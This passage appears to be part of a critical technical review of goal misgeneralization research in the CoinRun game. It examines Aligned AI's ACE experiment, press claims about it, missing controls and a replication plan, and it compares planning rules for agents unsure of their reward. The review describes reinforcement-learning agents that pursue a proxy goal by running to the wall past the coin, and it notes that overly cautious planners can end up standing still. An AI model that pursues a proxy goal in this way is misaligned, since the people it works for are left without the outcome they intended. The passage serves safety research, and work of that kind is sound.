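| Agent reaches the wall without the coin | Never seen | 0 | 1 |
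| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any choice of values for the two middle rows fits the training data. Besides the coin and wall rewards, the possible choices include a strict one that rewards only a coin at the wall and a generous one that rewards either event. The algorithm had to find the coin and wall rewards, which correspond to human concepts, without being told that coins and walls exist.

### From game frames to two rewards

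Armstrong and colleagues first trained an agent as Langosco and colleagues had, for 200 million steps with the coin always at the right-hand end. They used this *standard agent* for comparison.

The labeled data for ACE came from the same kind of levels and was divided into situations that earned a reward and situations that did not. Each situation consisted of the last two images of the game, because the character has momentum and a single image cannot show its speed or direction. A bar across the top recorded the agent's latest action as a shade of gray. The paper defines a reward function as depending on both the state of the game and the action taken. Drawing the action into the picture combines the two in one visual input, which makes predicting reward much like classifying images.

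For unlabeled data, the agent explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places. It moved mainly to the right and saved the images from its first 50 steps in each level, or at most 2,500 steps in total. It received no reward in these levels.

That is a small sample, and most of it could not help distinguish the two rewards. The agent can earn each reward only once per level, when it first reaches the coin or the wall. Taken literally, this means the rewards can differ on at most two steps per level, or 4% of the saved data. The real share was probably lower, because many levels take more than 50 steps to finish, so the agent often would not have reached the wall before the recording stopped. But it would have run into some coins by accident, and reaching a coin in the middle of a level does distinguish the two rewards.

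ACE compared these images with the labeled ones and produced two reward functions. $R_0$ corresponded to reaching the right-hand side, and $R_1$ to reaching the coin. The paper calls ACE a proprietary algorithm and does not give its loss function. When Daniels and colleagues published their loss in 2025, they reported tests on images and text but none on CoinRun.

One way to use the two rewards was to train a *prudent agent* to maximize the average of $R_0$ and $R_1$, which requires no further information.

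The other was to ask a person. The agent could present two pictures, one that scored highly under each reward, and the person would pick the one that showed success. This is easier for the person than labeling frames one at a time, and the one bit of information it provides is enough to determine which reward applies in every future level, provided that one of the two candidates is right. The paper says this exchange "could" happen and assumes the answer is obvious, which is reasonable for a coin in a video game. It does not test whether people choose correctly when the pictures are harder to interpret.

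After $R_1$ was selected, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with randomly placed coins, with $R_1$ supplying all of its rewards. This was only 0.05% as long as the original training, so the agent must have kept most of its skill at running and jumping and changed mainly where it was heading.

### The scores

Armstrong and colleagues tested each agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place and counted how often it got the coin. To estimate how many coins an agent would hit by accident, they used an untrained baseline that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right.

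| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (%) | Points above baseline | Points above standard agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-moving baseline | 55.50 | – | −3.63 |
| Standard agent | 59.13 | 3.63 | – |
| Prudent agent, average of both rewards | 65.42 | 9.92 | 6.29 |
| ACE agent, one human choice | 71.70 | 16.20 | 12.57 |

Because there are so many test levels, their random selection shifts each figure by only about 0.4 points either way. The differences between these four agents on this test are therefore real.

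The paper reports a "more than four-fold improvement" for the ACE agent over the standard agent. This is the ratio of the two agents' leads over the baseline, 16.20 to 3.63, or about 4.5. The same ratio for the prudent agent is 2.7, which the paper reports as more than two-fold. The ACE agent collected 21% more coins in total than the standard agent, or about 6,300 more in 50,000 levels.

The 12.57-point difference between the agents is a better summary than the ratio because it does not depend on the baseline. Subtracting a baseline is reasonable, since an agent deserves no credit for coins that it would have hit anyway, but the standard agent's lead over the baseline is so small that the ratio depends heavily on which baseline is used. If a slightly worse right-moving program had scored 50%, the same two agents would have shown a 2.4-fold improvement. If a better one had scored 58%, the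 improvement would have been twelve-fold.

The ACE agent missed the coin in 28.30% of levels, or about 14,150 of them. The standard agent missed it in 40.87%, so ACE reduced misses by a little under a third. The ACE agent closed 36% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, while the standard agent closed 8%.

The prudent agent's score is almost exactly halfway between those of the standard agent and the ACE agent, so about half of the improvement required no human answer. The midpoint is probably a coincidence, since averaging two rewards does not necessarily average the resulting scores.

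Armstrong and colleagues point out that these percentages are not comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues. One of the earlier paper's authors confirmed to them that the two teams had used different baselines and said that the new way of scoring was reasonable. Langosco and colleagues used the invisible coin as their baseline, and they counted goal misgeneralization only when an agent both missed the coin and reached the end of the level.

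The second difference affects how to interpret the misses. Suppose that in 100 levels an agent gets the coin 59 times, runs past it to the end 30 times, and dies or gets stuck 11 times. Armstrong and colleagues would report a score of 59%, with 41% missed. Langosco and colleagues would report goal misgeneralization in 30%, because the other 11 misses are failures of competence. The ACE agent's remaining misses could likewise include deaths, as well as levels where it went for the wall or where the learned reward was wrong, but Armstrong and colleagues do not report how many there were of each.

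### Turning back for the coin

Armstrong and colleagues note that the standard agent could have a higher coin rate because it jumps better. They attribute its small lead over the baseline to avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. They therefore looked at what the agents did in individual levels.

In one short level, both agents jumped over the coin and landed to the right of it. The standard agent then jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it. The ACE agent turned around and collected the coin. This is the most persuasive evidence in the paper that the agent's goal had changed, because neither greater skill at moving right nor a reward for reaching the wall would explain why it turned back.

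In another level, the coin was on a ledge with monsters beyond it. The standard agent stayed at the left-hand side, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin and finished the level before the monsters came near. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' goals. An agent heading for the wall has to get past the monsters, but an agent heading for the coin can ignore them because the level ends when it gets the coin.

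That explanation is plausible, but the second example is weaker than the first. An agent that had become less cautious during its extra training might also have jumped, and on this level it would have hit the coin whatever its goal was. The paper illustrates both behaviors with selected levels and does not report how often they occurred. Counting how many times each agent turned back for a coin would have measured the change of goal more directly than the overall score does.

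### The claim to have solved CoinRun

The paper's full title is *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*. Its abstract states that ACE can solve "one of the key standard challenges" in the field, and its introduction concludes more broadly that the problem of generalizing goals is solvable. The closing section is more modest in places, calling success in one test environment "a good start", but also suggests that the algorithm could scale to a full solution.

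With two learned rewards and one human choice, an agent collected noticeably more coins than before and, in at least one level, went back for a coin it had passed. This is progress on a problem that more training levels of the same kind had failed to fix. But researchers had not agreed on a score at which CoinRun would count as solved, and most people would not call the problem solved when the agent still misses more than a quarter of the coins.

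The abstract also states that the agent uses no new reward information in the new environment. The agent never received the game's own reward there, but the choice between two pictures is information about which reward function is correct, which the training data lacked. Strictly, the statement applies only to the prudent agent and its 65.42%. A footnote says that the agent will eventually be able to make the choice itself but leaves that for later papers.

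Aligned AI went further in a press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, announcing that it was the first to "surpass" the CoinRun benchmark. According to the release, ACE notices the changes in the new levels and works out that it should go for the coin, "just as a human would". Rebecca Gorman, the company's chief executive, called the result "a seismic shift for countless industries" and predicted benefits for self-driving cars and robots. The release contains no scores and does not mention the human choice.

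In a *Fortune* article about the company's claim, Kahn (2023) did report the scores, 59% and 72%, and cautioned that the method still had to hold up in real-world testing. He attributed the 59% to "the previous best AI software", but it came from the standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues had trained for comparison, with no attempt to prevent goal misgeneralization. He also described the 55.50% baseline as an agent performing random actions, but that agent chose randomly only among three ways of moving right, which is a much better strategy in CoinRun than pressing buttons at random.

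Kahn makes a more important error about how the agent settled on the coin. In Kahn's account, ACE forms two hypotheses about its objective, tests which one better accounts for the new data and repeats the process until one fits. The new data could not have settled the question this way, because both rewards fit every labeled example and the new levels came with no rewards to check them against. The 72% figure is for the agent that received the human answer. Armstrong wrote separately that the company had methods for choosing the best reward without human feedback, but the published experiment did not use them.

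Kahn also reported that the agent needed 50 examples with the coin in different places to learn the correct objective. Armstrong told Kahn he had seen good progress with half as many, and that the company wanted to reduce the number until a system could find the right objective the first time it encountered unfamiliar data. The 50 examples are the levels the agent explored to produce the two rewards. The agent then trained in the new kind of level for 40 times as many steps as it had spent exploring, to learn to act on the reward it was given.

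## Missing controls and the search for replications

The standard agent had no such extra training, which is one reason the result needs independent replication. As of December 2026, no replication appears to exist, whether as a paper, code repository, forum post or student thesis.

### Other experiments on the same games

Shah and colleagues replicated the failure, in which the agent runs past the coin, but not the remedy. Because several teams have worked with these games, the result can look better tested than it is.

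Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried a different remedy, letting an agent in CoinRun ask an expert for its next action. They believed they were the first to study asking for help as a remedy for goal misgeneralization, and they do not cite the 2023 experiment, although it also used a human answer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not cite it either. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses a version of Maze I. It trains a reward model on a language model's preferences, then continues training the agent in the original kind of level. None of these projects trains two reward models to disagree.

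### What an outside team would have to guess

The standard agent is easy to reproduce because Langosco and colleagues published the code for the games and the training. ACE is harder to reproduce because Armstrong and colleagues published neither its loss function nor its code. When the company announced the result online, it wrote that the algorithm and some demonstrations would soon be available for testing, but it does not appear to have publicly released the CoinRun code.

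The loss that Daniels and colleagues published in 2025 may be the missing algorithm or related to it. Four of the CoinRun paper's five authors also worked on the 2025 paper, which also uses the name ACE and describes the method as patent pending. Aligned AI's chief executive had told Kahn in 2023 that a patent for ACE was pending. Before the CoinRun experiment, Armstrong said in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* that the company's image method used fairly standard gradient descent and that a write-up was on its way.

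However, Daniels and colleagues call ACE "a class of algorithms" and present their loss as one example of that class, for images and text with two possible labels. They do not cite the CoinRun paper. Without confirmation from the company, an outside team could not be sure it was testing the 2023 algorithm.

The published settings would also fit the CoinRun data poorly. If the exploring agent reached a coin away from the wall, or the wall without the coin, in half of its 50 levels, 25 of the 2,500 frames, or 1%, would be useful. The lowest mix rate in the 2025 tests was 10%.

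With batches of 64 frames and a bound of 0.01 split between two disagreement groups, ACE would select $64 \times 0.005 = 0.32$ frames per group, which rounds down to zero, so the target loss would disappear. The version that pools the groups rounds up, so it would select one frame from every batch, although about half of the batches would contain no useful frame. Batches of several hundred frames might solve this, but the team would then be testing its own adaptation of ACE.

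### One score for each agent

Armstrong and colleagues report a single score per agent, with no error bars, and do not state how many times they trained each agent. Testing on 50,000 levels measures one trained agent's score to within about 0.4 points, but it does not show how much the score would change if the training were repeated with a different random seed.

If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. The ACE agent's lead of 12.57 points over the standard agent is more than twice this standard deviation only if $s$ is below about 4.4 points. The prudent agent's lead of 6.29 points meets the same threshold only if $s$ is below about 2.2 points.

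Nobody has published a value for $s$. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure was consistent across seeds, so the standard agent's score may be fairly stable. The ACE agent's score depends on chance in more ways, including the starting weights of the reward models, the 50 levels explored and the extra training. On the bird photographs, ACE with a bound of 0.1 had a spread of 12.8 points in worst-group accuracy, about as large as its lead in CoinRun. Worst-group accuracy is especially noisy, so this is only a hint that the variation could be large.

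### The extra training

The main confound is that the ACE agent trained for an extra 100,000 steps in levels with randomly placed coins, so the agents being compared differ in both their reward and the kind of level they practiced on. The final test used different levels, so the ACE agent could not have memorized them, but it could have learned habits that lead to more coins without making the coin its goal.

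Trinh and colleagues' results suggest how this could happen. They trained a policy to decide, at each step, whether an ordinary CoinRun agent or an expert should choose the action. This policy saw only the ordinary agent's internal features. It collected far more coins than the ordinary agent alone, yet it called the expert less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It tended to call the expert near ledges, where the agent must decide whether and how far to jump. Coins were often on ledges, so an agent that merely changed how it jumped there might collect more of them by accident.

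Trinh and colleagues conclude that the ordinary agent's features do not represent the coin at all. If the same was true of the standard agent in the 2023 experiment, the ACE agent had to learn to recognize the coin during its extra training. That training lasted 100,000 steps, which is only 200 to 2,000 playthroughs at 50 to 500 steps per level. This may still have been enough, because Trinh and colleagues examined only the network's second-to-last layer, and earlier layers could contain information about the coin. The ACE agent also turned back in one level, which is hard to explain unless it had learned to recognize the coin.

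The prudent agent is a partial control. If it had as much extra training as the ACE agent, the extra training alone cannot explain the ACE agent's full gain, because the prudent agent scored about six points lower. But Armstrong and colleagues report how long the extra training lasted only for the ACE agent. A cleaner control would train a copy of the standard agent for 100,000 steps in the same levels, using the learned reward for reaching the wall. If that agent also scored about 72%, the choice of reward would have made no difference.

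### The choice of baseline

Making the coin invisible, as Langosco and colleagues did for their baseline, controls for skill better than using a program that moves right. An agent that survives longer passes more places where a coin could be, so it hits more coins by accident than a clumsy program. If the standard agent would hit an invisible coin in 59% of levels, its 3.63-point lead over the right-moving program would be entirely due to skill. Testing every agent on the same levels with the coin visible and then invisible would show how much each agent's score depends on seeing the coin.

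### How anyone knows which reward is right

One reader of the online announcement asked what ACE was. Another asked about a second example in the announcement, in which smiling faces had a red bar under them and frowning faces had a blue one. This reader wondered how the method could work without a lot of pretraining or specialized knowledge, and how anyone could know that it was really choosing between the expression and the bar.

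Armstrong does not appear to have published a direct reply, but he had discussed the general problem in the AXRP interview. He called asking a human a "stopgap" for current systems and said it would not ultimately work. He considered choosing among the candidates a smaller problem than making sure the right one was among them. This makes the secrecy about ACE a bigger problem, because the undisclosed algorithm produced the candidates.

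He also explained how the unlabeled data affect which candidates a method can find. Suppose the training images show either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve in either digit would also be enough to classify them. If the unlabeled images include a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If they instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, a different distinction is useful.

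In CoinRun, the exploring agent's movements determine which events appear in the unlabeled data. If the agent touched coins as often as the right-moving baseline, it would have touched about 28 in 50 complete levels, and probably fewer in the part it recorded. A different way of exploring might have produced a different second reward.

The human choice is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a picture of the character touching a coin shows only that the reward model scores that picture highly. The model could still give low scores to other coins, or high scores to frames without one. Armstrong and colleagues do not report how accurately the two learned rewards matched the wall and the coin. An outside team could measure this, because the game's code records when the character reaches either one.

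### A fair replication

A replication could train ten standard agents with different random seeds, make several copies of each, and give every copy the same extra training but with a different reward. Copies of the same agent start with the same skills, so comparing them removes much of the variation between seeds. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* used a similar approach on a larger scale in simple mazes, where 96 of its 298 agents came from further training copies of 12 agents.

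| Reward during the extra training | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No extra training | Reproduces the standard agent |
| Learned wall reward | Measures the effect of practice in the new levels |
| Learned coin reward | Tests the remedy |
| Average of the two learned rewards | Tests the prudent agent |
| Second reward model trained without a disagreement loss | Tests whether diversification is necessary |
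| Second reward model with random disagreements | Tests whether any change of reward would help |
| The game's own coin reward | Shows how much this amount of training can achieve |

The team would build the model with random disagreements by training it to fit the labeled frames but disagree with the wall reward on a few randomly chosen target frames. Trinh and colleagues' results show why such a control matters. All their methods for deciding when to ask for help improved on the unaided agent, but asking at random times worked about as well as the best of them.

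The last row would show how good the learned coin reward is. If agents trained on the game's own reward reached 73%, a score of 72% with the learned reward would be nearly as good, and most of the remaining failures would come from the short training. If they reached 90%, the learned reward would be the main problem.

The 2023 experiment also lacks an agent trained from the start with the true reward and randomly placed coins. Trinh and colleagues trained such an agent as their expert. Its performance is a useful reference but not a strict upper limit, because policies that switched between the expert and the ordinary agent did better than the expert alone.

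The computing time would be manageable. Training the ten standard agents would take 300 hours on one graphics processor, at about 30 hours each, and each copy's extra training would take about a minute at the same speed. Testing an agent on 50,000 levels would take far longer than that minute, since 200 steps per level adds up to 10 million steps. Using 5,000 levels instead would raise the sampling error to about 1.4 points, which is worthwhile if the time saved is used for more seeds. If the difference between two copies varies across standard agents with a standard deviation of 5 points, ten standard agents would give the average difference to within about 3.6 points.

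The reward models need repeated runs too. For each standard agent, the team could collect frames in several ways, such as moving mainly right, moving at random, or letting the standard agent play each level to the end. It could also vary the number of levels explored. Someone who does not know how each reward model was trained should choose between them, using a rule fixed in advance. Runs where neither model learned to reward the coin should count as failures, because leaving them out would make the method look more reliable than it is.

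Besides measuring the overall score, the team should count how often each agent dies, gets stuck, or turns back for a coin it has passed. The remedy would have strong support if agents trained on the learned coin reward turned back more often and collected more coins than agents trained on the wall reward or the random reward.

Armstrong and colleagues expected ACE to solve many of the other goal misgeneralization tests, so a replication should include the rest of the Procgen variants. Maze I is the closest to CoinRun, with a corner in place of the wall. In a similar maze game by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an algorithm can compute the best possible return in every level, which gives the strict upper limit that CoinRun lacks. In Maze II, the method should produce one reward for yellow objects and another for diagonal lines, and the team should train agents on both, since either could be the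 intended goal.

Keys and Chests would be a useful negative control because a second reward model could add little to its training rewards. If agents trained on either learned reward improved by about the same amount there, the extra practice would be the likely cause.

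## How an agent can act on several candidate rewards

The prudent agent in the 2023 CoinRun experiment had learned two rewards, and no person had told it which was correct, so it maximized their average and got the coin in 65.42% of levels. Such an agent could instead maximize the lower of the two rewards, or ask a person which is correct. These methods can produce quite different behavior, even in a level with one coin and one wall.

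### Averaging can send the agent to the wall first

Suppose the coin is 20 steps from the start and the wall is 50 steps away, so going back from the wall to the coin takes another 30. Each candidate reward pays 1, for touching the coin or for first reaching the wall, and averaging halves both. Touching the coin ends the level but reaching the wall does not. The agent can take the coin at once, or jump over it, touch the wall and come back. With a discount of $\gamma$ per step, the two routes are worth

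$$\text{coin only: } \tfrac12\gamma^{20}\qquad\qquad \text{wall, then coin: } \tfrac12\left(\gamma^{50}+\gamma^{80}\right)$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the coin alone is worth 0.409 and the detour is worth 0.526, so the agent runs past the coin to the proxy. With $\gamma=0.95$, the coin alone is worth 0.179 and the detour is worth 0.047, so the agent takes the coin.

The detour is the better choice only when the discount factor is above about 0.984. Cobbe and colleagues used 0.999 for CoinRun, which makes the detour better whenever the coin is less than about 480 steps from the wall, as it is in almost every level. A risk of dying on each step has the same effect as a lower discount factor. With $\gamma=0.999$, the detour would still be better at a 1% risk per step, but not at 2%.

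The result also depends on when the level ends. If touching the coin did not end it, the agent would do best to take the coin on its way to the wall, whatever the discount. If reaching either the coin or the wall ended the level, the agent would go for the coin because it is closer. These effects of the discount and the ending rule are unrelated to which reward the designer intended.

The agent's choice also depends on the relative scale of the rewards. Both reward models output about 1 for successes in the training levels, but their outputs can differ on unfamiliar frames. With $\gamma=0.99$, the agent goes straight for the coin if the wall model's reward is less than 0.61 times the coin model's. With $\gamma=0.95$, it takes the detour if the wall model's reward is more than about 4.4 times the coin model's.

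Armstrong and colleagues say their prudent agent tries to achieve both goals, but the agent's score does not show how often it went to the wall first.

### Planning for the worst candidate

A worst-case planner chooses the policy whose lowest return under any candidate reward is as high as possible:

$$\max_\pi \min_i V_i(\pi)$$

Here $V_i(\pi)$ is the discounted return of policy $\pi$ under candidate $i$. Taking the coin immediately earns nothing under the wall reward, so its worst case is zero. The detour earns something under both rewards, so the worst-case planner prefers it to the immediate route at every discount, even when the detour's guaranteed return is very small.

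Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, note that worst-case planning generally leads to conservative policies. They instead minimize the largest regret across the candidate reward functions, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for a given reward function. In their method, an imaginary adversary chooses the reward function, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues' adversary chose the levels.

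The table applies the three rules to the example. Higher values are better for the average and the worst case, but lower values are better for maximum regret.

| Rule | Discount | Coin only | Wall, then coin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.99 | 0.409 | 0.526 | Detour |
| Worst-case return | 0.99 | 0 | 0.448 | Detour |
| Maximum regret | 0.99 | 0.605 | 0.370 | Detour |
| Average return | 0.95 | 0.179 | 0.047 | Coin |
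| Worst-case return | 0.95 | 0 | 0.017 | Detour |
| Maximum regret | 0.95 | 0.077 | 0.342 | Coin |

Here, minimizing regret leads the agent to choose the same route as averaging, and the agent switches routes at the same discount under both rules. Neither rule lets the agent learn that the designer wanted the coin.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a designer who writes a reward function by hand and leaves something out. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. If the designer was thinking only of grass and dirt, the lack of a penalty for lava is not evidence that lava is harmless.

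In their model, the reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, $w\cdot\phi$, where a feature might be the number of grass squares crossed. Write $\tilde w$ for the weights the designer wrote and $w$ for the intended ones. The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto \exp\left(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi\right)$$

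Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count of the paths a robot takes in training when it follows $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ measures how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi\right)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the probability of the candidate before seeing the written reward. $Z(w)$ sums the exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, so rating every path highly doesn't make a candidate more probable. No training path crosses lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero, and every value from a heavy penalty to a large bonus stays as probable as it was at the start.

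Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample a set of candidates from this distribution and plan for the worst case among them. They note that maximizing expected reward would discard the information about uncertainty, because it is the same as using one reward function with the average weights.

They tried two versions of worst-case planning. In one, the imaginary adversary picks a single candidate for the whole path. In the other, it can pick a different one at each step $t$:

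$$\max_{\text{path}}\;\sum_t\min_i\; w_i\cdot\phi(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at that step. The step-by-step version avoided lava much more reliably. They suggest that this is because it needs only one sampled candidate to be pessimistic about each type of terrain, whereas the other version needs a single candidate that is pessimistic about all of them.

Using the lower of the candidate rewards at each step would fail completely in CoinRun. The lower of the coin and wall rewards is always zero unless the coin is at the wall, so the agent would have no reason to move in a level where the coin is elsewhere.

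Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose action A beats action B by 2 under one candidate and loses by 1 under another. If B counts as zero under both, A's worst case is −1 and the planner chooses B. If A counts as zero under both, B's worst case is −2 and the planner chooses A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. Counting the starting position as zero makes the robot stay put when the candidates disagree strongly. Counting the average features from training as zero makes it fall back on familiar behavior, and the second choice worked best in their tests. In CoinRun, familiar behavior would include running to the right-hand end.

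### The Lavaland experiment

The main test was a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot entered the lava.

In the simplest condition, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that both identified the terrain correctly in training, but in the test one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. This condition is close to a complete spurious correlation.

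In both conditions, the robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. When its sensors conflicted, it headed for a target where their readings agreed. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle has no place where the candidate rewards agree, so the same planning rule helps less there.

In a harder condition, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of terrain features, and it had no lava detector. The designer's reward was a linear fit to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target squares. The robot still mostly avoided lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labeled each square as grass, dirt or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

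The method can only choose among rewards that its features can express. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described by the red, green and blue values of its color. A weighted sum of those values is unlikely to match the intended reward. The method also has to solve planning problems while it infers the reward, which they call a bottleneck. Applying it to CoinRun would require features that distinguish the coin from the wall, a distinction Armstrong wanted a program to discover.

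### Caution from an ensemble of reward models

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, learn the candidates with neural networks instead. They train 2,000 reward models on the same familiar data. The models differ only in their starting weights and in the order in which they see the examples. The agent then builds its policy by repeating these steps 100 times:

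1. Draw $N$ reward models from the collection.
2. Find the $k$ models under which the current policy does worst.
3. Change the policy to do better on the average of those $k$.

They call this a *k-of-N* policy. Setting $k=N$ is the same as averaging, while 1-of-20 is close to planning for the worst case. The update in step 3 shifts probability toward actions that would have done better so far. They prove that the policies approach the best possible k-of-N policy with more repetitions, provided the agent knows how its actions change the world.

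In the first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Naming the digit correctly earns 1, and naming it incorrectly earns 0. The eleventh action, described as asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training, the agent saw pictures of clothing and letters.

An agent that trusted a single reward model chose help for less than 2% of the clothing pictures. The 1-of-20 policy chose help 29% of the time when it was built for all the clothing pictures together, and 89% when it was built separately for each picture. For letters, the separate policies chose help 68% of the time. The letters for which they did not choose help were mostly ones that look like digits, such as "o" and "s". Caution did little harm on familiar digits, where every policy was at least 96.9% accurate and chose help less than 2% of the time.

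Separate policies are more cautious because the method can pick the most pessimistic models for each picture. A model that is pessimistic about clothing on average may still be optimistic about a given boot.

The next task has no help action. Guessing digit $a$ earns $a+1$ if correct and loses $(a+2)/9$ if wrong, so a guess of 0 wins 1 or loses 0.22, while a guess of 9 wins 10 or loses 1.22. If all digits are equally common, always guessing any one digit loses 0.1 on average. Low guesses are therefore cautious only in that their possible gains and losses are smaller. The robust policies guessed lower digits on clothing, and the difference was smaller on letters.

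In a third version, help was available only when an extra signal was on. The robust policies used it often when it was available and never when it was not. They had not been told which action was safe in any of these tasks.

The last task was a driving game on a grid. The car earns 1 point for each space it moves forward, loses 2 points for each space off the road, and loses twice its speed when it hits an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road. When obstacles appeared on the road, the less cautious policies almost always drove at full speed, while the more robust ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some of the reward models had generalized from crashes beside the road to crashes on it, and the robust policies took those models' predictions into account.

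### Whether the ensemble would find the coin

An ensemble like this probably would not separate two rewards that coincide in training when one is much simpler to learn, because nothing in its training pushes the reward models to disagree. The models' predictions can differ widely on clothing because it is unlike anything in the digit data. But a CoinRun frame with an empty right-hand wall looks much like a success from training, so all the models could confidently give it a high reward. Lee and colleagues' results on bird photographs suggest the same limitation, since choosing between two ordinary networks barely improved on averaging them.

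Caution helps only if the sample includes a model that rewards the coin. If 1% of the 2,000 models reward the coin, a sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one. If 5% do, the chance is 64%.

Ordinary training can sometimes produce useful disagreement, as it did in the driving game, and the color preferences in Maze II depended on the random seed. In a 2021 preprint of their paper, Mohammedalamen and colleagues warn that whether a robust policy is cautious depends critically on the distribution of its uncertainty. A developer could replace the ensemble with reward models trained to disagree, because the k-of-N method only needs a collection of reward functions to draw from. But the published implementation stores a separate decision for every state and evaluates each policy exactly, so it would need substantial changes to work on CoinRun's images.

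### Asking a person

One answer can be worth more than a better planning rule. In the worked example with $\gamma=0.99$ and two equally likely rewards, the best plan without help has an expected return of 0.526. An agent that knew which reward was right would average 0.711, because it could go directly to the coin or the wall. The gain of 0.185 recurs in every such level, while the person has to answer only once. (A few labels could also reweight the candidates without settling on one.)

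In Regan and Boutilier's method, the agent asks a person yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reward for an action in some state is at least a certain amount. Each answer narrows the range of possible rewards. The agent uses the regret calculation to choose each question, so it can leave most rewards vague and ask only about those that could change its plan.

Trinh and colleagues instead let their CoinRun agent ask an expert for help during play. They measured the share of time steps on which it asked, without setting a penalty per question. If a level takes 200 steps and the agent asks on 10% of them, it uses 20 expert actions per level, or 20,000 over their 1,000 test levels. By comparison, Armstrong and colleagues' method needs a single answer.

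Trinh and colleagues first had the agent request help when it was unsure which action to take. It rarely did so when it came to the coin, because it was confident about running past it. It mostly requested help after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already made the mistake. A detector for unusual images did better, but the agent's requests still showed no relationship to whether a coin was in the middle of the level. When the detector worked from the raw screen, it barely improved on the agent's own uncertainty, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels.

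An agent with two reward models could ask for help when the best action for the coin reward differs from the best action for the wall reward. Moving right is the best action for both rewards until the agent is close to the coin, so the best actions first differ just before the agent would make its mistake. Trinh and colleagues trained a policy directly on the test levels, using the screen image, and it learned to ask at similar moments. It asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when the coin was absent.

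*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) subtracts $\alpha\bar R$ from the agent's reward for each step under the expert's control, where $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose an expert always earns a reward of 10 in 100 steps, so $\bar R=0.1$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the agent loses 0.5 for ten steps of help and 5 for a whole level. With $\alpha=1$, an agent that hands over the whole level earns a net reward of zero on average.

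Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, over a range of prices for the expert's help. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random again did surprisingly well. In CoinRun, one of the environments, the test levels were harder than the training levels, but the coin wasn't moved to a new place. The results are therefore more informative about when an agent needs help with a difficult jump than about when it has the wrong goal. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that real experts' costs vary over time, while the study used a fixed price per step.

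*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent must ask a mentor for help to avoid irreversible mistakes. The agent's overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each step, so a 99.9% chance per step falls to about 37% over 1,000 steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense, the rate of asking can fall toward zero while the agent does nearly as well as the mentor.

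*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes its basic idea as having the agent act alone when its situation is close to one where it has already asked a relevant question, and ask for help otherwise. For this to work in CoinRun, the measure of closeness must treat a moved coin as an important difference. Trinh and colleagues' image detector shows that such a measure can easily miss the change.

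### The price of caution

An agent that maximizes its worst-case reward may do nothing if it cannot ask which candidate is correct. For example, a third candidate might reward a coin at the wall but subtract 1 for touching a coin anywhere else. It would fit every training level as well as the coin and wall rewards do. With this candidate included, any route that collects a coin in the middle of the level has a negative worst case, and no route has a positive one, so standing still is as good as any other choice. Averaging the candidates would fail differently, because the coin reward and the new penalty would cancel out and leave only the reward for reaching the wall.

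Each additional candidate reward can lower a plan's worst-case reward but never raise it, so one absurd candidate can block a good plan. Training reward models to disagree as much as possible can therefore make worst-case planning less useful.

Caution can also make an agent miss unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain because it might be lava would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". They expect that the key to using the candidates well will be asking the designer follow-up questions.

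Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car so cautious that it never merges onto a busy highway. They propose a compromise between averaging and worst-case planning:

$$\max_\pi\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[V(\pi)]+(1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[V(\pi)]$$

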